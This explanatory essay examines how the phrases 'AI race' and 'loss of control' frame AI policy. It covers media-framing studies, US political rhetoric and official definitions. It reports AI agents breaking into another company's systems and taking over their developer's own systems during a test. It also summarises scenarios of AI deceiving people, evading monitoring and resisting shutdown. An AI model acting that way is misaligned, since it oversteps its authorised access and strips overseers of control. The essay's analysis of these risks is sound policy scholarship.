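# "Race" and "loss of control" in AI policy writing, and their effect on how risks are perceived

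## What are the two phrases, and why might wording matter?

Policy writing on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often uses the phrases "AI race" and "loss of control". "AI race" describes AI development as a contest between companies or countries to be first. "Loss of control" means, roughly, that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, though official definitions differ on how severe the failure must be and whether control can return. Politicians, company executives and scientists use one or both phrases. Some critics argue that the phrases themselves cause harm, whether or not they describe AI accurately.

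A product release shows how freely a writer can choose a description. In November 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents them as office tools, under the heading "A new standard for professional work", and stresses better results at lower cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news item, gives Astra's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text in which companies meter AI use). Readers of this description will ask whether the model does the job and is worth the money. Although OpenAI's announcement includes a heading on safety, between cybersecurity and pricing, nothing in a product description prompts readers to ask whether the product should exist.

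The same release can also be told as a race. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers. OpenAI said that Astra had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost, and the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. This framing naturally leads readers to ask who is ahead, by how much, and how the other side will respond, rather than what the lead is good for or whether the contest ever ends.

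A writer can also describe the release as a step towards loss of control. According to InfoCity, OpenAI widened its monitoring because Astra is its first public system to reach "high" on the company's scale for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over what it called "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg adds that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that, according to more than two dozen sources, the gap between AI power and human control was widening dangerously fast. A reader given this account will want to know whether staff can see what a system is doing and stop it. Price, usefulness and Anthropic hardly matter in this account, although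 pressure from a rival may partly explain when a company releases a model.

None of these descriptions is false. Bloomberg's short article has material for all three. They differ in what they make a reader look at.

### Frames and framing effects

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some features prominent and leaves others out. *Mainframes*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies this idea to news coverage of AI. Its "competition" frame includes any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies, military or not. Examples include "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". CSET also sorted the articles by their purpose in invoking the frame, which could be to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself. Word counts therefore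 need careful interpretation, because they include articles that mention the "AI race" only to call it a myth.

A framing effect is a change in people's judgements caused by how something is described, with the facts held the same. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from psychology in which describing crime as a "virus" infecting a city, rather than a "beast" preying on it, shifted people's support away from punishment and towards rehabilitation.

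To isolate the effect of wording, both groups in a comparison must get the same facts. Suppose one group reads that the United States and China are in an AI race, along with a paragraph on Chinese spending, and another group reads neither. If the first group then wants faster development, the spending figures may be the reason. Correlations don't isolate the effect of wording either. Cheng and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 usable answers from Americans who completed the sentence "AI is like…", and found that the metaphors, and the attitudes implicit in them, predicted about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. People who chose "thief" trusted it less. But someone who already distrusts AI is likely to choose a word like "thief", so the finding is little evidence of how hearing the word affects people.

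Wording might also affect policy without changing public opinion. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of risk and progress that shape agendas, funding and regulation. On this view, a government department set up to win a race could keep pursuing that goal after its staff had stopped believing there was a race, and an opinion poll would not measure this effect.

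### What the race is for, and who is in it

Much writing about an AI race concerns a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Other writers require only that it match capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be to us as we are to frogs. OpenAI has long defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

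These differences matter for the race description because it often treats AGI as the finish line. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the weaker claim that the model meaningfully approximates AGI. Competition continued after these claims. OpenAI released a successor within three months, and the press covered it as the next round against Anthropic.

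"Race" is mostly a vivid word for competition unless people believe that whoever builds a technology first will dominate the rest. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that no part of American automobile policy rests on winning a "car race" with China. Countries compete over cars, but few people think that the first to build a better one will dominate the others. Some do think this about superintelligence, and they call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage.

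The word "race" has three distinct uses. Companies race one another for customers, researchers and perhaps AGI. States, in most accounts the United States and China, race one another for economic weight and global influence. In an arms race, as scholars of international relations strictly define it, rivals build up military power in response to each other. Unlike a race on a track, an arms race has no finish line.

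Some writers keep to these distinctions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the military arms race and the corporate race separately. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* is referring to weapons when it says that "an actual arms race" is already under way. Others use the term more loosely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", which covers chatbots and accounting software as well as drones.

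The looseness matters because a person can believe in one race and not another. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the US–China race for global dominance as largely a fiction, but affirms a race to AGI among companies based mostly in the United States. If that is right, frantic competition among companies in California is not evidence that China is racing. In *AGI*, a set of lecture slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed many separate competitions in AI, with different and changing leaders, then asked whether a race to AGI would have a different dynamic because it might not allow many winners.

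### Who is talking

Much of the language of both race and control comes from AI companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens its history of the industry's race talk with a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025, in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Company leaders have also argued in public over how much control humans should keep, as Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* recounts. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 is titled "Winning the Race". China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing began with that plan, though how far Beijing sees itself as racing for AGI is disputed. Safety researchers, who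 study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, more often speak of control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. He was referring to an episode in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and took over part of OpenAI's own. OpenAI said the behaviour was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. Critics object to both kinds of language. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI race* ties race rhetoric to growing state support for large-scale AI development, and *Yellow Techno-Peril* finds older Western fears of China in the talk of an arms race. The Nature editorial objects to doomsday talk about AI.

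### The risks of talking about a race

The best-known early statement of the worry about wording is *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which considers the risks of both an actual race to develop AI and the race narrative. It warns that developers could cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict could become more likely. A real race could have these effects because a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skip tests. The paper also makes the less obvious claim that talk of a race could help cause them. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on that paper, says the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

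Later writers have described how talk of an AI race could help bring one about. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) suggests that the race metaphor may be a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. One government announces that it is in a race and spends accordingly. A rival takes the spending as a sign of hostile intent and spends more itself, and the first government then points to the rival's budget as proof that it was right. International relations scholars call this pattern the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm others, who respond in kind. Arbel and Tokson add that a description can start it. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, likewise attributes the power of the arms-race framing more to its ability to fulfil itself than to its accuracy.

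Talk of a race can also narrow the choices that people consider. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that once everyone assumes a race, there is little room to question it. Shared safety standards or slower development start to look like ways of losing. American talk of a race can also affect debate in China. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Arbel and Tokson note that the race also gives a convenient excuse to companies that already wanted to spend less on safety.

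Talk of a race could be dangerous even if it is accurate. The EA Forum's reference entry *AI race* discusses AI races as a topic within information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, and suggests that public talk of a winner-take-all contest may itself be hazardous. Showing that a race exists therefore does not by itself answer Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

A better reply is that talk and rivalry are hard to separate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's national ambitions. If officials talk of a race because a rival is investing heavily, the talk may be mostly a symptom, in which case changing the wording would not reduce the corner-cutting. A second reply is that silence can also do harm. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said that the risks of moving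 too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems whose aims do not quite match those of the people in charge. Even if he is badly wrong about the balance, officials who avoided the subject would serve the public poorly if a rival were close to a decisive advantage. The evidence so far that race talk does harm is also thin. Arbel and Tokson write only that the metaphor "may" work as they describe, and the complaint in Shanghai is one remark. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh give good reason to treat race talk as a possible cause in its own right, but judging how large a cause it is would take a different kind of evidence.

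The same suspicion can apply to "loss of control". The Nature editorial contends that the spectre of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, because each wants to benefit from the machine and control it. If so, warnings about losing control could feed the race that many of the people giving them want to stop.

### Three questions to keep apart

Disputes about these phrases often confuse three questions: whether the phrases are accurate, whether they persuade, and whether they have changed policy. Their accuracy depends on what companies and states are doing, and on whether operators have in fact been unable to stop their systems. Their persuasiveness does not depend on the facts about AI development, and the useful evidence about it comes from experiments that vary only the wording of a text. Judging their effect on policy requires the history of particular laws and decisions,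 including whatever else might explain them.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A phrase can be accurate and still have little effect on the public. It can also influence officials without influencing voters. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done, which could be true whatever the public thinks and whatever China is actually doing. But if talk of a race leads governments to race, the description becomes more accurate, so a judgment of its accuracy in 2018 may not hold in 2026.

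## Who talks about an AI race, and how often?

Histories of AI race talk usually start in 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in AI, but American politicians had begun to worry a little earlier. According to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened a hearing in autumn 2016 by warning against "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments". He spoke of leadership rather than a race. In much of the early material, speakers likewise said they feared falling behind, and later writers described this as a "race".

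People who had this fear could now cite China's plan. That year the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and likened the contest to the space race. *Yellow Techno-Peril* quotes Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, who found fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" from before 2016 and more than 50,000 in 2018. Google's totals are rough estimates, but no plausible error would explain so large an increase.

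### The speakers and what they wanted

The fullest chronology is in Transformer, which draws on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. The four are critics of the race narrative, and they chose their examples to show what companies used it to request. Most of the statements are on the public record, so the quotations are more reliable than the impression the selection gives.

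Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, gave an early example in 2018. He was testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said Chinese technology companies posed "a real strategic and competitive threat", and that if the United States restricted work on things like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His comments suggested that competition with China was a reason to regulate lightly, although the hearing was about Facebook's handling of personal data.

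Military speakers wanted the government to do more. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defense secretary, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The AI Now Institute describes a change over these years from "a sporadic talking point to an increasingly institutionalized position". The commission's report fits that description because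 it turned concern about China into specific proposals for spending and policy.

Congress held many more hearings on AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and speakers brought up China in several ways. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies a recurring belief that it calls "AI nationalism": that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, agreed that something had to be done about AI but cautioned senators against copying China's regulations, citing China as an example of bad rules rather than as a competitor catching up. In California in 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, made the more familiar argument about competition with China. A campaign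 website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

By 2025 both parties had taken up the theme. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Within a week, Wang attended President Trump's inauguration and the next day ran an advertisement in *The Washington Post* about winning "the AI War". Wang's company, Scale AI, already held defence contracts, including one from 2022 worth $249 million. In February Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China. We are in an AI arms race", as Povolny reports in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (2025). Palantir sells software to armed forces, so an arms race is good for its investors.

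OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and bring it into every policy proposal. OpenAI gives beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies adopt more AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. The Wire China quotes OpenAI as saying that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". At a Senate hearing that May, Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the same committee for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

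The examples from 2026 are more routine, and the speakers' requests are more varied. In January Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declared an "AI arms race with China" while his committee was considering a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, wanted more coal production and warned that China's new coal-fired power plants had brought America close to losing. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, accused the administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by letting companies sell some chips to China. In March Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told a House subcommittee that "winning requires a whole-of-government approach", as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI, Robotics Need US Strategy to Stave Off China, Industry Says* (2026). He recommended, among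 other things, investigating Chinese robotics data as a national security matter.

In June the language became more heated. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain", according to an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). According to a second article on the site, *JUST IN* (2026), Mast and Banks described an "indefinite race" while arguing for a law to keep AI chips out of China. If the race is indefinite, there is no point at which emergency measures would lapse.

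Some people use the word "race" as a warning. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked a panel of experts whether "in this AI race, we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an article posted by Representative Dave Min's office. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and complains that nobody is regulating either. A count of speakers who say "race" would group Crane and Ferguson with Mast.

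People who agree that there is a race still disagree about what to do. Meeks and the administration both say they want to win, but they disagree about whether selling chips to China helps. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that the narrative is "used to unlock" policies, from overriding state laws to export controls, that need to be evaluated on their own merits. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, told a subcommittee in January that saying America must win the race was now "commonplace", and he worried that his colleagues kept repeating it without a strategy.

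### What the counts show

The main evidence on how often people talk about an AI race comes from two CSET studies that looked for the "competition" frame in news coverage. Quotations can show only that prominent people talk about a race.

The first study, by CSET, covered more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in three outlets: the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 because coverage of other aspects of AI grew faster. Most uses were explanatory. In the United States, CSET found that the people who most often invoked the frame to urge a change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. These are broadly the same groups that appear in Transformer's chronology, and the overlap helps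 corroborate it because CSET had no particular case to make against the industry.

The second study, *Contending Frames* (2021), was much larger. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for four frames, including "Killer Robots" (weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision), "World Without Work" (AI replacing human labour) and "Economic Gold Rush" (AI generating enormous wealth).

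| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four frames, but only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 per cent of those mentioning AI, used any of them. A great deal of AI coverage was business reporting that took no view of what the technology meant for society. A congressional aide who read Defense One would have come across the AI race much more often than someone who read only about earnings and product launches.

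These numbers are small partly because of the search method. A computer search flagged an article for the competition frame if it mentioned AI within 20 characters (about three or four short words) of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". This would catch "AI arms race" but miss "rivalry between Washington and Beijing over artificial intelligence", where the two terms are too far apart. The search could also flag irrelevant articles, such as one that uses "AI competition" to mean a contest for student programmers.

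The other frames had looser rules about where their terms could appear. An article generally counted as Killer Robots if it mentioned AI and contained a term such as "autonomous weapons", "human control" or "existential risk" anywhere in the text. Competition was still more common despite its stricter rule about distance, though its list included everyday words like "battle" and "conflict", which made matches more likely. Because the Killer Robots list combines terms about weapons and control, the study doesn't show how race talk compared with talk of losing control. Some warnings about control would have been counted under Killer Robots, and others under no frame.

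Three services that distribute companies' press releases, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 occurrences of the competition frame, or about 30 per cent. PR Newswire alone has 380, against 105 in *The New York Times*. Much of what the search picked up was therefore companies describing their own markets, such as a supplier announcing its edge in the "battle" for AI customers, rather than discussion of competition with China. The paper notes that the frame covers both geopolitical and business competition, so its totals are a poor guide to how often Americans read about a race between nations.

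Both studies are now dated. The second ends in 2020, two years before ChatGPT and the American export controls on advanced chips. It doesn't cover the superintelligence debates or almost anything in the chronology above, from the national security commission's final report onwards. The list of four frames reflects what seemed important in 2020.

Later studies of AI discourse do not extend the series. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, companies, academics, campaigners and social media users in the European Union, Britain and the United States, much of it from committee meetings. Company speakers repeatedly used the metaphor of a race, while campaigners and academics used many different metaphors. Stone argues that the industry therefore sounds coherent to legislators and its critics do not. The study shows which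 metaphors each group prefers, so its results can't be compared with CSET's percentages. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews of AI professionals. They identify whether to speed AI up or slow it down as one of the central disputes, but their method sorts texts by topic and was not designed to count a phrase. They also note that there is still relatively little large-scale research on AI discourse.

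The evidence of frequency for 2025 and 2026 is indirect. A House committee called a hearing "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party", and a member of Congress complained that he kept hearing the phrase. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that both parties favoured keeping America's lead at another hearing in June. Race talk in Congress is very likely more common than it was in 2020, but this material doesn't show how much it has grown, or whether its share of all AI talk has grown at all. The CSET share peaked in 2015 because other talk about AI grew faster, and the same could have happened again.

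### Talk outside the United States

Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that the narrative of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The claim does not extend to AI competition in general, a frame also used outside the United States. In the first CSET study, the foreign institutions most often linked with using that frame to urge action were the French and Russian governments.

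Chinese leaders also talk about competing. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though he did not name the United States, as Wong notes in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (2025). The American Action Plan, by contrast, names a race in its title. Transformer adds that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like an endpoint to reach. However, Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

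This evidence consists of a few official texts and the impressions of specialists. Official texts show what a government chooses to publish, which may not be what China is aiming for. Searching Chinese-language newspapers, as CSET's approach suggests, would test Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim better than more quotations would. It would also reduce the dependence on one scholar. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric and *When the Chips are Down*, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on him for this point, so these works are not fully independent sources.

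### Is this the fear of Japan again?

McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* gives a different account of the rhetoric's origins. "Yellow Peril" is an old name for the fear, in Europe and America, of invasion or domination by East Asian peoples. McInerney argues that this fear focused on Japan in the 1980s, when Japanese carmakers were beating Detroit's, that it persisted after Japan's economy faltered in the 1990s, and that talk of an AI arms race has now redirected it to China.

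McInerney's examples go beyond ordinary rivalry between governments. In 2023 US Air Force general Richard Moore suggested that American military AI was more ethical because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass". The journalist Craig Smith traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and to the "docility" with which its citizens accept control. McInerney also draws a parallel between the consequences of rivalry with Japan and with China. In 1982 two men from Detroit's car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death in an attack fuelled by anger at Japanese competition. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department's China Initiative looked for economic spies, and *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

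McInerney set up daily Google alerts during 2022 and 2023, skimmed the headlines and picked out relevant articles, most of them American. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a kind of rhetoric exists and how it works, but it doesn't show how much of the coverage is like General Moore's remark and how much is about chip supplies.

Americans looking for a historical comparison tend to choose the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that popular discussion often invokes the US–Soviet nuclear arms race, even though scholars mostly reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, examines writing built on the same comparison. McInerney's own examples include Senator Tom Cotton, who, arguing for a ban on visas for Chinese graduate students in science, likened their access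 to American universities to letting Soviet scientists into laboratories during the Cold War. If Americans already talked about the Soviet Union in zero-sum terms, they did not need ideas about Asia to talk about China that way.

Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and an American ally, while China is an authoritarian state and a military rival. McInerney acknowledges this difference and says that it intensifies the older fear. But it is also an alternative explanation for the hostility, and the two explanations are hard to separate. For example, Drexel (2026) argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that a moral contest over the character of the technology underlies the military and economic one. Someone could make the same argument about Russia if Russia led in AI.

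The Japan parallel best explains attitudes that rivalry with the Chinese government does little to explain, such as the theory of Confucian docility and suspicion of Chinese American researchers as a group. The 88 per cent figure needs careful interpretation, because a programme aimed at Chinese espionage would charge many people with ties to China whatever its motive. The same investigation's more damaging finding was that the programme drifted from espionage to cases with any connection to China. McInerney has identified a real strand in the rhetoric, but the Cold War fits more of the evidence as an explanation of why Americans describe AI as a race.

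### Belief and interest

Critics often go further and suggest that the industry doesn't believe what it says about a race. The financial interest is easy to document. The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms". A political fund launched by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has funded an advocacy group that advertises the race on television. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* cites a WIRED report that a group with technology backers paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat, though a paid video isn't evidence of what its maker does or doesn't believe.

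However, people can believe a claim that serves their interests, so the useful evidence is behaviour that helps distinguish sincere believers from opportunists. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer recounts, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is the most direct testimony of insincerity in the record, but it is one official's judgement. Zuckerberg's warnings came two years after he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. That looks opportunistic, but China released its AI plan between the two events, and he may have changed his mind.

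Government officials' private remarks are a better guide to what they believe than their public ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 Axios report that senior members of Biden's team were "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from winning. Officials who used the theme only because it was convenient would probably drop or soften it in private. These conversations were with journalists, though, so they were not wholly private. Graylin thinks American strategy is misguided, but accepts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that it reflects "genuine strategic concerns".

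Other evidence supports weaker conclusions than people draw from it. Stone infers from the consistency of the industry's race language that companies choose it strategically. But the civil servants in the same sample used the metaphor of a journey just as consistently, and companies that compete for customers have an obvious reason to talk about competing. OpenAI's habit of tying every proposal to China shows what it thought would persuade the Trump White House, but not whether it believed the argument, because lobbyists choose arguments to suit their audience either way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay urging the United States to beat China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. The fund gives him a financial stake in the story, but someone who sincerely believed the story might also start such a fund.

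The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also funded CSET and RAND. Transformer's article names the foundation among the groups that shaped Biden's China policy. This funding doesn't make the article's chronology wrong, just as OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't mean China's progress isn't real.

The most informative case would be a company that kept talking about a race when doing so cost it money. The dispute over chip exports doesn't provide one, because Nvidia and Anthropic have each reached the conclusion that suits their business, though both may be sincere. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers who want those chips, argues that America wins by withholding them.

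## What does "loss of control" mean in laws and reports?

The fear of losing control of machines is much older than talk of an AI race. In a talk from the early 1950s, the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that machines would at some stage take control. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines because they fear this will happen. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, notes that Turing mentioned the idea only in this talk, which was published after his death, and that Butler's machines never take control.

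In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), warned about machines that people could not effectively interfere with once they had started them. Such a machine would be dangerous if it kept pursuing the wrong purpose, even if it had no ambition to rule. Later definitions of loss of control cover Turing's concern about who runs human affairs, Wiener's concern about whether people can stop a particular machine, or both.

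For most of the following decades, the worry was rare in the press. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million articles, everything the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to May 2016, and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked which hopes and concerns it expressed. "Loss of control" meant humans losing control of powerful AI systems, as in the Skynet films or *Ex Machina*. The workers found 231 mentions in thirty years. As a share of AI articles, though, the concern was more than three times as common by the end of the period as in the 1980s.

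The figure of 231 is probably somewhat too high, because a paragraph was counted if even one worker voted for it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted did not express that concern. The category was also broad. One of their examples, from 2009, is about scientists debating limits on research that might lead to humans losing control of computer systems with jobs "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone".

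Governments were using the phrase "loss of control" by 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper for that November's AI Safety Summit, lists it with misuse and societal harms as a risk from the most advanced AI. Since then, several governments and expert groups have used the phrase in laws, bills and codes, with different meanings.

### The official definitions

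Much of the recent literature starts from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition, which defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, the last condition is instead that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

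A crisis could meet one definition but not the other. If operators saw no clear path to regaining control one evening but found one the next morning, that could meet the 2025 definition but not the 2026 one. The 2026 definition covers a case that the 2025 one arguably doesn't, in which everyone knows how to regain control, say by shutting down most of the world's data centres, but doing so would have terrible consequences.

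The 2026 edition also separates loss of control from the ordinary misbehaviour of today's AI. Its scenarios require systems that can plan over long periods, deceive people, evade monitoring and resist attempts to stop them. The systems must also tend to use these abilities against human control, and people must have deployed them where they can do so. According to the edition, systems at the time showed early signs of these abilities, but not enough to cause loss of control. That assessment dates from February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

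The scenarios vary in severity, and some experts think they could end in human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* goes a little further and reads the 2026 definition as covering only catastrophic and existential risks. The paper adopts the definition for that reason, because emergency planners need to know which events deserve an exceptional response.

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of priorities for AI safety research, is close to the older wording. Its definition, quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research, covers "advanced AI systems such as AGI" operating outside human control with no clear path back. AGI is only an example here, so the definition could apply whether or not AGI has arrived.

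The European Union's definition is closer to Wiener's worry. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By this definition, a company whose off switch had stopped working would already have lost control, even if the model was still behaving well and no one had noticed the fault. The definition does not require the loss to be permanent, and the chapter treats difficulty of reversal only as something that may contribute to a systemic risk.

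Other parts of the chapter exclude trivial cases. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to deal with these risks.

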